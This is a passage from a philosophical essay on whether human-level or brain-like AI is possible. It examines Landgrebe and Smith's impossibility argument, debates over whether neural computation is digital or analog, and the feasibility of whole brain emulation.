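Few critics deny that the brain is complex. Simon grants it for the sake of argument, although it is not settled whether brain activity is chaotic or only close to chaos when people are thinking well. But "complex" has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. Rapaport observes that Landgrebe and Smith come close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model predictively. On that definition, the fourth premise is trivially true, but nobody knows whether the brain is a complex system. If "complex" means having the seven properties, the brain is probably complex, but Landgrebe and Smith then have to prove that nobody can model a system with those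 properties.

Landgrebe and Smith don't prove that no mathematics can model the brain. Rapaport's main objection is that they show at most that no known mathematics can, whereas their conclusion requires that no possible mathematics can. Turing showed that a general method for solving the halting problem would lead to a contradiction, which rules out every such method. Landgrebe and Smith instead go through the available methods, including differential equations, models of random processes and neural networks, and argue that each one fails. This can't rule out a method that nobody has thought of yet. Their comparison with perpetual motion has the same weakness, because well-established laws of physics forbid a perpetual motion machine, but Landgrebe and Smith cite no comparable law against models of complex systems.

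Landgrebe and Smith reply that the new mathematics would have to be a greater advance than calculus, and that physicists including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded it would never come. "We are not holding our breath," Smith says in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022). Their argument is a reason to expect a long wait. Rapaport calls it an appeal to authority and adds that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

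In the symposium, Landgrebe and Smith gave the further reason that human mathematical ability probably has biological limits, and that it extends only to regularities. This is a conjecture about people, and the claim about regularities is misleading, because probability theory describes coin tosses extremely well even though nobody can predict the next one.

Some of the complexity researchers Landgrebe and Smith cite also seem to disagree with them. One of their main sources is a textbook by Stefan Thurner, Peter Klimek and Rudolf Hanel, who, as Rapaport points out, reject the claim that complex systems "will never be understood" and call such systems "algorithmic". Landgrebe and Smith replied that "algorithmic" here refers to processes in nature, which follow laws we cannot work out, and not to computer programs. They may be right about the word, but that does not account for the remark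 about understanding. Still, scientists can understand a system without being able to predict it well enough to build it, so the textbook does not refute Landgrebe and Smith.

Landgrebe and Smith defend a weaker claim in 2026 than they did in the book. In the book they said that a mathematically impossible problem would remain unsolved whatever the data. Now they say that a computer might well be able to calculate what a complex system does once someone knows its equations, parameters and starting conditions, but that nobody can obtain these. A full quantum description of a brain, for example, would require the state of about 10<sup>26</sup> particles. They call this shortage of information "in-practice unobtainability". How serious it is depends on the level of detail that intelligence requires, since some complex systems can be modelled without full detail, as when meteorologists forecast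 the weather without tracking air molecules.

Engineers can train a network on examples without knowing the equations, but Landgrebe and Smith argue that this does not get round the shortage. Engineers adjust the network until its average error on the training examples is small, and hope that its error on new examples will be small too. Theory guarantees this only if the new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones, meaning that each kind of example is as common as before. According to Landgrebe and Smith, human beings and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the distribution keeps changing and the guarantee never applies.

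This does not follow. The gamble is non-ergodic, but its rule never changes, so a program trained on a few thousand rounds could learn the two multipliers and use them in every later round. Even when the distribution does change, a program with no guarantee of success may still succeed. Someone who learned to drive in Leeds has no guarantee of coping with the traffic in Naples, but most people would manage. In a separate and more precise argument, other researchers have tried to prove that learning human behaviour from examples is intractable.

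### Machines and language

Landgrebe and Smith's claims about language are the easiest to check. Rapaport quotes several from the first edition. They called mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for human-level AI, and said it was impossible even to begin to collect enough data to train a network that could respond appropriately in any given conversation. They said machines would fail by, for example, answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question or not understanding a pun.

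Landgrebe and Smith had given their reasons in 2019. Conversations vary as much as human life does, and speakers leave much of what they mean unsaid. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method machines had used to master Go, needs an automatic score for the machine's moves, and Landgrebe and Smith thought nobody could define one for conversation. They expected most people to notice quickly that they were talking to a machine. This was a fair description of the chatbots of the time, which gave bland answers and became less coherent as a conversation went on. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, answered only 4.1% of the questions correctly in one test.

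The first edition came out in August 2022, only a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, as Hastings (2024) notes in *In Our Own Image*. OpenAI's engineers had found a way to score conversation. People ranked possible replies, a second network learned to predict the rankings, and its predictions served as the score. The conversational systems of 2026 can discuss almost any subject at length, refer back to what the user said much earlier, recognise an emergency and explain a pun. They make mistakes, but the first edition was badly wrong about what such systems could do.

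In the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), Landgrebe and Smith keep their core argument and apply it to large language models such as ChatGPT. They describe AI systems as pieces of mathematics that cannot think, feel or will. They had already said in the symposium that ChatGPT changed nothing. They said it computes the most likely continuation of a text and could not keep up a conversation that met any psychologically demanding need. They also repeated that suitable training data could not be obtained, because after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the universe.

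The number of possible conversations is enormous, as they say, but this is evidence against their view. No model can have been trained on more than a minute fraction of these conversations, so a model that converses well must be able to generalise from that fraction.

Landgrebe and Smith still predict that machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model processes). Taken literally, the prediction is already false, because almost any long message is a new sequence and language models routinely answer such messages. They may mean unfamiliar kinds of situation, which are harder to test. They are right that test questions often leak into training data. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on a well-known programming test after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had not solved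 consistently. Its staff found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. These findings are a good reason to distrust some scores, but they don't explain how a model can discuss a letter that its user wrote this morning. Landgrebe and Smith accept that faulty tests do not prove their thesis.

People also disagree about whether language models have passed the imitation game. According to Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), some think the models have passed and therefore show signs of intelligence, others think they have passed without being intelligent, and others think they have not passed.

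Landgrebe and Smith called mastery of language sufficient for human-level AI, so they cannot say that a machine has mastered language but still lacks human-level intelligence. They have to deny that any machine has mastered it, which becomes harder as the systems improve. A critic of very hard AI has an easier position, because they can accept that a language model converses as well as a person and still object that its process differs from the brain's.

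## The view that the brain's processing is not digital

The most familiar argument that AI systems work differently from brains is that computers are digital and brains are not. This objection counts more against very hard AI than against human-level AI, which may use any method.

Even if the objection is correct, very hard AI only has to be a machine, which need not be digital. Signorelli (2018) says in *Can Computers Become Conscious and Overcome Humans?* that the brain may not process information digitally, and that a machine able to surpass people completely should no longer count as a computer. Such a machine could still be very hard AI if it worked the way the brain does.

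### How the brain came to seem digital

Neurons signal by firing, or producing a brief electrical pulse called a spike. A neuron either fires or does not, much as a statement in logic is either true or false. In 1943, McCulloch and Pitts used this likeness to build a model in which a neuron's output is always 0 or 1. University of Washington's *McCulloch–Pitts “neuron”* lists the model's other simplifications. Time advances in steps equal to the delay at a synapse, all inputs that encourage firing count equally, and a single inhibitory input keeps the neuron from firing. A model neuron with two inputs works as an "and" if it fires only when both inputs are active, and as an "or" if one is enough. A large enough network of these neurons can compute any function of yes-or-no inputs.

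According to Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, biophysicists were already studying networks of neurons mathematically, but using logic and computation to explain what the networks do was new. Engineers also took up the idea. John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design early electronic computers, described them in notation taken from McCulloch and Pitts, according to The Brains Blog's *Alan Turing and Neural Computation*. So brains and computers looked alike on paper partly because people were describing computers as networks of idealised neurons.

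Von Neumann wrote that nerve pulses "can clearly be viewed as two-valued markers". Gebicke-Haerter (2023), in *The computational power of the human brain*, quotes the remark and rejects it for most kinds of neuron. But von Neumann thought the nervous system was only partly digital. In *The Computer and the Brain* (1958) he described processes that change from digital to analog and back. For example, nerve pulses make a muscle contract, the contraction varies in degree, and receptors in the body turn it into pulses again. *Biomimetic Random Pulse Computation* credits von Neumann with the first proposal, in 1956, for brain-inspired computing that works by counting pulses.

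Dreyfus argued against the belief that the brain works with something like on-off switches, which he called the "biological assumption". He cited evidence that the firing of neurons has analog features. Few AI researchers still held the belief by the early 1970s, so he met little resistance. His argument removed one reason for expecting digital computers to think, namely that the brain was itself a digital computer, but it did not show that they cannot think.

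### What a neuron does

A typical neuron receives signals on branches called dendrites. At most synapses, the sending neuron releases a chemical, a neurotransmitter, which slightly raises or lowers the voltage across the receiving neuron's membrane. These changes vary in size and fade as they spread. Gap junctions, channels that let current flow directly between cells, also connect some neurons. Gebicke-Haerter considers them genuinely analog and notes that they can weaken fast signals such as spikes while letting slower changes through.

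The neuron adds up the changes in voltage, which leak away over time. *Spiking neural state machine for gait frequency entrainment* recommends the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron as a simple model of this. Suppose that each input raises the voltage by 6 millivolts, that the neuron fires when the total rise reaches 15, and that 63% of any rise leaks away every 10 milliseconds. Three inputs at once raise the voltage by 18 millivolts, so the neuron fires. If they arrive 10 milliseconds apart, the rise peaks at about 9 and the neuron does not fire. Gaps between 0 and 10 milliseconds give peaks between 18 and 9. In the McCulloch–Pitts model, by contrast, inputs add up fully if they fall in the same time step and not at all otherwise.

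A spike can travel a metre along the neuron's output fibre without fading, because the fibre keeps renewing it. Spikes look much alike, but Gebicke-Haerter points out that they vary in height and width, which affects how much neurotransmitter the neuron releases. *Thermodynamic Formalism in Neuronal Dynamics and Spike Train Statistics* mentions that most neurons in the retina, the light-sensitive layer of the eye, do not fire spikes. They use graded voltages instead.

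Since one spike is much like another, a neuron conveys information mainly by how often it fires and when. *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* gives the example of noctuid moths, which bats hunt by sound. Neurons in the moth's ear fire faster as the bat's calls get louder. The moth steers away from faint calls, but if they are loud, the bat is close, and the moth acts erratically, for example by closing its wings completely. The number of spikes in any period is a whole number, but the gaps between them can have any length.

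When a spike reaches the end of the fibre, the neuron releases neurotransmitter in packets. The number of packets is always whole, but it varies from spike to spike, and their effect on the next neuron is graded. Hormones and neuromodulators such as dopamine act more slowly and can change how readily large groups of neurons fire. Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, wrap around most of the brain's synapses and influence them.

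| Step | What varies smoothly | What comes in separate units | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage changes in dendrites | Their size and timing | Little, though some branches have thresholds of their own | Continuous |
| Summation | The running total | Nothing until the total reaches the threshold | Continuous |
| The spike | Small differences in height and width | Firing or not firing | Discrete, nearly |
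| Firing rate and timing | The gaps between spikes | The spikes | Mixed |
| Release at chemical synapses | The effect on the next neuron | The packets | Mixed |
| Slow chemical modulation | Concentrations | Nothing that is known to matter | Continuous |

Some researchers have defended a view closer to the original McCulloch–Pitts model. Softky (1995), in *McCulloch-Pitts strikes back*, proposed that neurons in the cortex work as binary devices with a precision of less than a millisecond, and argued that this explains their irregular firing better than averaged rates do. If so, individual spikes matter more than most models assume. But the McCulloch–Pitts model requires all neurons to operate in step, and the brain has no known clock that would keep them so.

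### Spikes that are not digits

Piccinini and Bahar (2013), in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition*, argue that neural computation is neither digital nor analog but a distinct kind. They accept that the brain computes, in a broad sense that covers both digital and analog computers. On their definitions, digital computation requires strings of digits, not just discrete signals, and analog computation requires continuous signals. A train of spikes fits neither definition because it is graded, like a continuous signal, but consists of separate spikes.

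In The Brains Blog's *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021), Piccinini denies that neural computation is digital, mainly because it depends on the frequency and timing of spikes. If the neurons in a moth's ear fire at half the rate, they signal a quieter sound. Strings of digits don't depend on speed in this way. The word "cat" is the same whether it is typed slowly or quickly, because only the letters and their order matter. Piccinini allows that there may be exceptions among neural processes, and considers whether there are any an interesting empirical question.

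Piccinini and Bahar conclude that neural computation needs specially designed mathematics. This claim is much weaker than Landgrebe and Smith's, because Piccinini and Bahar expect that people can develop the mathematics. Their argument also does not tie thinking to living tissue. Piccinini told a reader of the blog that the rules of neural computation depend on features such as the frequency and timing of signals, which different physical mechanisms can share. Engineers could therefore try to use other materials to build a machine that exchanges pulses according to the same rules.

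In a later post on The Brains Blog, *Cognitive Science and the Different Kinds of Computation*, Piccinini says he knows of no refutation of his argument, and that informed writers more or less agree that neural computation in general is not digital. He is not a neutral judge, but the argument rests on well-established facts about neurons and a reasonable definition of "digital".

However, the argument is about neurons, and a device whose parts are not digital can still do digital computation, as a computer chip does with continuous voltages. *On the computational power of noisy spiking neurons* proves that networks of noisy spiking neurons can imitate any logic circuit with any desired degree of reliability. A person who multiplies two long numbers on paper also manipulates digits by rules, whether or not their neurons are digital.

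*Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) proposes that the brain represents information in two formats, a continuous one tied to the senses and a discrete, symbol-like one for tasks such as planning, language and logic. This is only a hypothesis, but it is compatible with everything Piccinini and Bahar say about spikes, because neurons that are not digital could still carry out digital reasoning.

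### Analog without being continuous

Maley thinks the brain is literally a computer, and probably an analog one. His definition of "analog" does not require continuity, partly because some analog computers had parts that moved in jumps. In *Analog Computation and Representation*, Maley (2020) describes a component with a rotating contact whose output drops from 9.6 volts to 7.5 and then to 2.1, without passing smoothly through the voltages in between. The component is still analog because 9.6 volts represents 9.6 and 7.5 volts represents 7.5, so a larger number always gets a higher voltage.

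A digital computer, by contrast, represents nine as 1001 and ten as 1010, so going from nine to ten raises one voltage, lowers another and leaves two unchanged. Maley says that an analog computer represents a number's quantity, whereas a digital computer represents its name.

His definition requires the amount of some physical property, such as height or voltage, to specify the quantity being represented. As the quantity rises, this amount must either never fall or never rise. The definition also includes a resolution, *r*, the smallest difference in the property that counts. For a clock with a ticking second hand, *r* is one tick. If the hand has moved by a tick, time has passed, but half a second can pass without any movement. If the hand trembles slightly after a tick, the trembling represents nothing.

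By this definition, the firing rate in the moth's ear is analog even though it consists of separate spikes. Maley (2018), in *Analog Computation in Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, gives gap junctions and the variations in individual spikes as further examples. Piccinini accepts Maley's main conclusion, given Maley's definition, so their disagreement is largely about what "analog" means. Other philosophers define the term differently. John Haugeland considered a stack of silver dollars digital even when a croupier counts the coins by the stack's height, but by Maley's definition the height would be an analog representation.

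The moth is an easy case because loudness comes in amounts. It is harder to say what amount could represent "Tuesday" or "unless". In some of the brain's maps, what matters is which neurons are active, and it isn't obvious that these maps fit a definition based on a single magnitude. Maley calls the extension to large groups of neurons somewhat speculative, and admits that neural computation may be something else entirely.

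Some critics deny that the brain is a computer of any kind. In The Transmitter's *The brain in theory*, Romain Brette argues that neither a brain nor a person can literally be a computer, because nobody can program them. Maley replies that computation does not require software, since analog computers have none. This dispute hardly matters for very hard AI, because a machine could share the brain's processing whether or not anyone calls it computation.

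### Biological computationalism

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru think that the brain's processing is inseparable from its physical make-up. They introduced this theory, biological computationalism, in a paper published online in 2025. In *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*, Milinkovic (2026) attributes three properties to brain computation. It is hybrid, because discrete events such as spikes and continuous processes such as the diffusion of ions keep affecting each other. It is "scale-inseparable", because processes in molecules, cells, circuits and the whole brain are too closely connected to divide into layers. It is also metabolically grounded, because the brain's limited energy supply shapes how it represents things and learns.

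The second property is the most important one for very hard AI. Engineers design computers in layers, and *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers*, in The New Atlantis, explains that one can understand how each layer behaves without looking at the others. The same word processor can run on chips that work in different ways. Milinkovic denies that the brain has a boundary between program and hardware, writing that "the algorithm is the substrate". A change to the ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane, can change how the neuron adds up its inputs and therefore what the circuit computes.

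Milinkovic and Aru are trying to explain consciousness, and Milinkovic accepts that digital systems can become more capable. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarises their theory, biological computationalism, as allowing minds to be made of non-living materials in principle, if those materials reproduce the brain's computational properties. So the theory is compatible with very hard AI, although it suggests that engineers would have to build a new type of hardware.

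It is less clear that the three properties are necessary, even for consciousness. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that Milinkovic and Aru have not fully shown that they are, since the properties may just be how biology produces consciousness. The same doubt applies to intelligence. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, point out that people rely on biological features of the brain to add whole numbers, while calculators add them without such features. They ask anyone who thinks that biology gives brains special abilities to show that only living things can have the relevant feature and that the feature matters. They are discussing consciousness, but this is a fair test for intelligence too.

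Experiments can also test how closely the scales depend on each other. In the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of neurons that controls the stomach, experimenters connected a living neuron to a simulated one. *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms* reports that the system compensated for changes in the simulated cell and still worked as well as before. At least in this circuit, a cell's inner workings can change a good deal without disrupting the circuit's function. This result may not extend to human thought, and the paper still argues that a successful imitation of human cognition would need many kinds of components.

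Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Biological computation*, describes biological computing as "medium-flexible", which means it can work in several materials but in a narrower range than digital computing can. Kirkpatrick compares this with artificial hearts, which can take over pumping for a while but cause problems such as blood clots because they are not similar enough to real ones. If the brain is like this, engineers may be able to replace its materials with some others but not with any they like, and they will have to find out by trial which ones work.

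### What "the brain is analog" can mean

Someone who says the brain is analog may be talking about its signals, how it represents things, what it can compute, or the difference between calculating a process and undergoing it. These are separate claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The claim about signals has the best support, because voltages and chemical concentrations in the brain do vary smoothly. It is also the weakest objection to digital machines. The voltages in a computer chip vary smoothly too, and Turing accepted that the nervous system is continuous but thought a digital machine could still imitate it. Smooth signals count against a digital machine only if very hard AI must have parts that behave physically as neurons do. Even then, engineers could build it with parts that are not digital.

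The claim about representation matters more, because very hard AI has to use the brain's internal codes. A program that modelled the moth would normally store a rate of 40 spikes a second as the binary number 101000. If the rate rose to 41, only the last digit would change, whereas in the moth the spikes would come faster. *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* concludes that digital computers can approximate analog computations but perform them in a fundamentally different way. This is a good reason to doubt that such a program is very hard AI, however well it performs. A defender of the program could reply that its code is the variable called "rate", which does rise with loudness, and that the binary digits are only hardware. People who accept this reply read "the brain's kinds of processing" more loosely than Maley would.

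Even if the brain's representations are analog in Maley's sense, a machine with clearly separate states can use the same kind. Engineers could build a device entirely from on-off switches that sent out pulses more often as a sound got louder. Its pulse rate would be an analog representation, since Maley allows analog representations to change in steps. The device would also be a discrete-state machine in Turing's sense.

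The claim about computation would be the most damaging if true. If intelligence depended on the brain computing something that no Turing machine can compute, no program could bring a digital computer to human level. But the slide rule shows that smooth signals and analog representation do not imply that the brain computes any such thing. Piccinini and Bahar's argument does not imply it either, because a different kind of computation need not be more powerful.

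Some of the known differences between brains and digital computers concern efficiency. *Networks of Spiking Neurons* (Maass, 1997) found that spiking networks are more powerful than networks of McCulloch–Pitts neurons in terms of the number of neurons they need. This could make a digital imitation bigger or slower without making it impossible. Klatzmann and Doerig point out that a digital model can still preserve a chaotic process's long-run statistics, so chaos does not rule out a digital imitation either. The claim that the brain can compute more than a digital machine needs a separate argument based on the mathematics of continuous systems.

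The distinction between calculating a process and undergoing it goes back to Searle, who used the example of a simulated storm. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, develop the point with Alexander Lerchner's "abstraction fallacy", the mistake of treating an abstract description of a physical process as if it were the process, and apply it to robots. A robot's camera turns light into a voltage, a converter turns the voltage into digits, the program works on the digits, and motors turn the result into movement. Because the program deals only with the digits, Bishop and Nasuto deny that a camera and motors are enough to make the robot conscious.

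Bishop and Nasuto extend the criticism to philosophers such as Piccinini, who treat computation as a real property of physical mechanisms. They reply that the physical facts alone do not determine which states count as different, where the system ends or how to interpret its states. For example, an electronic circuit that gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high is an "and" if high means 1 and an "or" if high means 0. If all computation depends on an observer in this way, the brain's does too, and whether a machine shares the brain's procedure may be partly up to the observer. The moth is a difficult case for this view because its wing muscles respond to the firing rate in its ear, and an observer's choice of labels makes no difference to whether it escapes.

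Bishop and Nasuto's objection applies to analog computers as much as to digital ones. Maley describes an analog computer that calculates how a weight on a spring will move. A voltage swings back and forth and settles as the weight would, but the machine contains no spring. If a digital simulation of a brain cannot be conscious because it only calculates, then an analog simulation cannot be conscious either. A replica would avoid the objection, and Bishop and Nasuto leave open the possibility of artificial consciousness in a machine with the right physical organisation.

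Their conclusion about consciousness is harder to apply to intelligence. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, but a robot can catch a real ball by using a program that calculates where the ball will land. The objection therefore does not apply to human-level AI. It rules out a digital program as very hard AI only if sharing the brain's processing means undergoing the same physical process, and no discovery about neurons can settle whether it means that.

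## The view that a brain can in principle be copied

Some people think engineers could build human-level AI by copying a brain, without first working out what a mind is. The usual proposal is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in great detail, turning the scan into a software model and running it on a computer. Supporters reason that a brain is a physical system, so a powerful enough computer running an accurate model of it would behave as the brain does.

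### Chalmers's emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). Slightly simplified, it has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be human-level AI.

Chalmers concludes that there will be human-level AI within centuries, unless a disaster or a decision not to build it gets in the way.

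Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body seems to be one. Landgrebe and Smith could accept the premise that the brain is a machine too, since they agree that it obeys physics. Anyone who rejects the premise would have to believe that something non-physical influences what the brain does. Chalmers is sympathetic to the idea that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence of a non-physical influence that engineers could not reproduce. He does not consider the matter entirely settled.

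The third premise is true almost by definition. Chalmers counts something as an emulation only if it reproduces approximate patterns of human behaviour, and he measures intelligence purely by behaviour for this argument. This lets him set aside the objection by Searle and the philosopher Ned Block that an emulation might have no mind.

Most of the dispute is therefore about the second premise. Chalmers supports it by saying that a simulation can follow microscopic physical processes as closely as we like. Whether it can is partly a mathematical question about continuous processes. Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose deny that any computational machine could emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that the copy need not be an ordinary computer. Even if the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, as Penrose thinks, engineers might build a device that relies on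 them too.

This is a good case that copying a brain is possible in principle, but "we will have the capacity" is a stronger claim. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates that simulating a brain's individual molecules in real time would take 10<sup>43</sup> operations a second. A computer that performs 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second would need about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> years to simulate one second of brain activity, over twenty million times the age of the universe. A practical copy therefore has to leave out nearly all of the molecular detail.

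### Copying without understanding

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote their roadmap after a 2007 workshop. They say emulation appears to have a well-defined goal, unlike AI in general. An emulator needs a database of the brain's parts and connections, and the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment, but not an explanation of why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. In *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (2013), Sandberg describes this as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it".

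Someone who knows no Hungarian can copy a Hungarian poem letter by letter, and a person who reads Hungarian will be able to enjoy the copy. Ari Schulman, a critic of emulation, gives a similar example in The New Atlantis. A friend gives you a long list of instructions, each about as simple as checking whether two numbers are equal. If you follow them all, you will do the task exactly, but you may never find out that you were sorting books.

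If copying works like this, nobody has to write an equation for morality or search through 10<sup>301</sup> candidate programs. But someone copying a Hungarian text still has to know that accents matter, because *kor* means "age" and *kór* means "disease", and that the colour of the ink does not. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation needs similar understanding. Modellers have to understand the parts, recognise which data are relevant, and know enough about the brain's overall behaviour to test the result. Copying therefore avoids most of what we don't know about minds, but it requires us to learn more about neurons, which are easier to study by experiment.

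Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish several degrees of success in emulating a brain. A modest emulation would produce basic brain activity, such as the patterns of sleep and waking. A better one would have the full range of human behaviour and learning, and a better one still would resemble one particular person. Very hard AI requires the full human range, but not the original person's memories.

### Scanning, translating and running

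The scan has to cover the whole brain and show its thinnest fibres, which are about 50 nanometres across. Most people at the workshop thought this would take a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. A brain of 1.4 litres contains about 10<sup>21</sup> blocks of that size, so storing one byte for each would take about a billion terabytes.

Scanning a living brain this finely looks infeasible. In cats, the pulse alone moves the brain by 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres. Magnetic resonance imaging cannot show anything smaller than about 7.7 micrometres in living tissue, because water molecules drift during the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore expect technicians to preserve a brain after death, slice it and image the slices, probably with an electron microscope. This would lose the brain's ongoing activity and perhaps its most recent memories. But some people have recovered from near-drowning in cold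 water after their brain activity stopped, so a brain's structure seems to preserve most of what matters.

Translation turns the images into a model. Software has to line up the slices, correct distortions, trace every fibre from one slice to the next and find the synapses. It then has to identify each cell's type and estimate the strength of each connection. Neuroscientists have to supply equations that describe how each type of cell and synapse behaves.

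Running the model takes enough memory to hold it, enough processing power to update it, and fast links between processors. The model also needs a body and surroundings, real or simulated, because people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a convincing virtual environment would take several hundred trillion operations a second, far less than the brain model would need.

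In 2008 they expected the main obstacles to be raw computing power and money for scanning. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the main hardware limits for models of mammal brains are now memory and the links between processors, and that a shortage of data is a more fundamental problem.

### How much detail, and how much computing

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions. The table gives their 2008 figures for the eight levels whose processing needs they estimated. The years are their forecasts of when a million dollars would buy enough processing power to simulate a human brain at that level in real time. The earlier year is based on the rate at which supercomputers were then improving, and the later year on the slower rate for ordinary computers.

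| Level | What the model adds | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Forecast made in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10<sup>15</sup> | 2008–2023 |
| 4 | Firing of single neurons, changing synapses | 8,000 | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages within neurons | 10,000 | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2044–2087 |
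| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10<sup>7</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 2048–2093 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10<sup>8</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> | 2052–2100 |
| 9 | Where the complexes are in the cell | 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> | 2063–2119 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> | 2111–2201 |

These are rough estimates. The processing figure for level 5, for example, comes from dividing the brain into 10<sup>15</sup> small compartments and updating each one 10,000 times a second, at about 1,000 operations per update. Sandberg and Bostrom call their figures "quite debatable", but point out that a tenfold error changes the forecast by only about five years.

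In an informal poll, most people at the workshop thought that emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic about simpler models, and two thought that parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first. Even the range from 4 to 6 is wide, because level 6 needs ten million times as much processing as level 4.

A less detailed model of the brain needs less computing but more understanding. On the website Edge, the roboticist Hans Moravec writes that imitating the brain in larger units would reduce the computing required, but that devising the programs might be "superhumanly difficult". So the claim that we can copy a brain without understanding it is most plausible for the most detailed models, which need the most computing.

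### Whether the brain has separable levels

Whole brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A system has it if one can predict its large-scale behaviour without following its smallest parts. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser builds up without tracking its atoms, but they can't predict turbulent water this way because small eddies keep affecting large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom say that emulation is infeasible if the brain has no suitable level below which detail can be ignored.

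Schulman thinks supporters of emulation take this separation for granted because they think of the brain as a computer. Engineers design a computer's layers to be separate, but nobody designed the brain. In a later post for The New Atlantis, he says that supporters of emulation must explain what the mind's program is, what basic instructions it uses, which structures in the brain carry out those instructions, and which physical properties of the brain make no difference.

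Schulman was responding to an IBM simulation that journalists had described as a cat's brain. He argues that its makers implicitly answered his questions by treating the neuron as the basic unit, ignoring everything smaller and modelling only its electrical firing, but did not justify leaving out the rest.

Copying a brain does not require identifying the mind's program. A technician can copy a computer's entire disk without knowing what programs are on it, and the programs will still run. But this works only because engineers designed the disk so that only the stored bits matter. Nobody has identified the equivalent of those bits in a brain, so Schulman is right to ask which of a brain's physical properties make no difference.

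The brain may have separable levels even though nobody designed it. Nobody designed gases either, yet physicists can predict their pressure and temperature without following each molecule. The lobster circuit kept working with a simulated neuron in it, which is a small example of an evolved system tolerating changes at a lower level.

A physicist who commented on Schulman's post argued that neurons are too noisy for exact biological detail to matter. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly suggest that if a model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, its behaviour will be practically indistinguishable from something the brain might have done. Schulman replied that small errors may cancel out but may also add up, as when a processor malfunctions slightly but regularly. The argument from noise works for errors that vary at random, but not for an omission that always causes errors in the same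 direction, such as leaving out a hormone that makes millions of neurons slightly more likely to fire. Schulman considers it an open question whether emulation is possible.

### What a wiring map leaves out

Another objection is that a map of the brain's connections does not show what they do. Suppose a neuron fires when its voltage rises by 15 millivolts, and two other neurons connect to it. If each input adds 8 millivolts, the neuron fires only when both arrive together. If each adds 16, either is enough. The map of connections would be the same in both cases.

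Electron microscopes show the brain's wiring well but reveal little about the receptors and ion channels that help determine the strengths of the connections between neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody has solved the problem of inferring function from structure. Recording a brain's activity helps, but several settings of the model often fit the same recording. To choose between them, researchers may have to stimulate particular neurons and see how the others respond.

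Supporters reply that a scan can record more than wiring. In expansion microscopy, for example, researchers swell the tissue so that a light microscope can show synapses, while keeping labels that identify particular molecules. Researchers could study small animals to learn how a synapse's appearance and chemistry relate to its strength, and apply this to larger brains. This may not work well enough, but the objection applies only to present maps. A synapse's strength depends on physical features of the tissue, so a better scan might capture it.

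Researchers also have to decide which other features to include. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation would very likely need short-term changes in synapses and some undiscovered signalling chemicals. They thought glial cells might be needed, and that quantum computation was very unlikely to be. Researchers can include features they are unsure about if they have enough computing power, but they can't include a chemical nobody knows about. To discover one, they would have to notice that the model was going wrong and look for the cause.

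The "Neuron Doctrine" is the view that neurons' electrical firing is the only brain activity needed to explain thought. If it is wrong, a model of the brain may just need more detail. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, rejecting the doctrine might limit which algorithms would work without ruling out a digital machine.

Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024), in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, compare artificial brains with attempts to create life in a test tube. They write that scientists know all the molecular components of the simplest organisms, but nobody has put separated components back together into a living organism. The comparison is a useful warning that knowing the parts is not enough to rebuild the whole. It applies more to a physical replica than to a program, because a program would copy the arrangement of the parts from the scan and would not have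 to assemble molecules.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Supporters often argue for this view with a thought experiment about gradually replacing a brain's neurons. The scientist J. D. Bernal imagined something like it in 1929, and Moravec later popularised a version in the book *Mind Children*. A surgeon replaces one of your neurons with an artificial part that responds to every input as the neuron would have. The neighbouring neurons still receive the same signals, so they work as before. The surgeon then replaces the rest one by one. Your behaviour does not change at any step, so the result is a machine with human-level intelligence.

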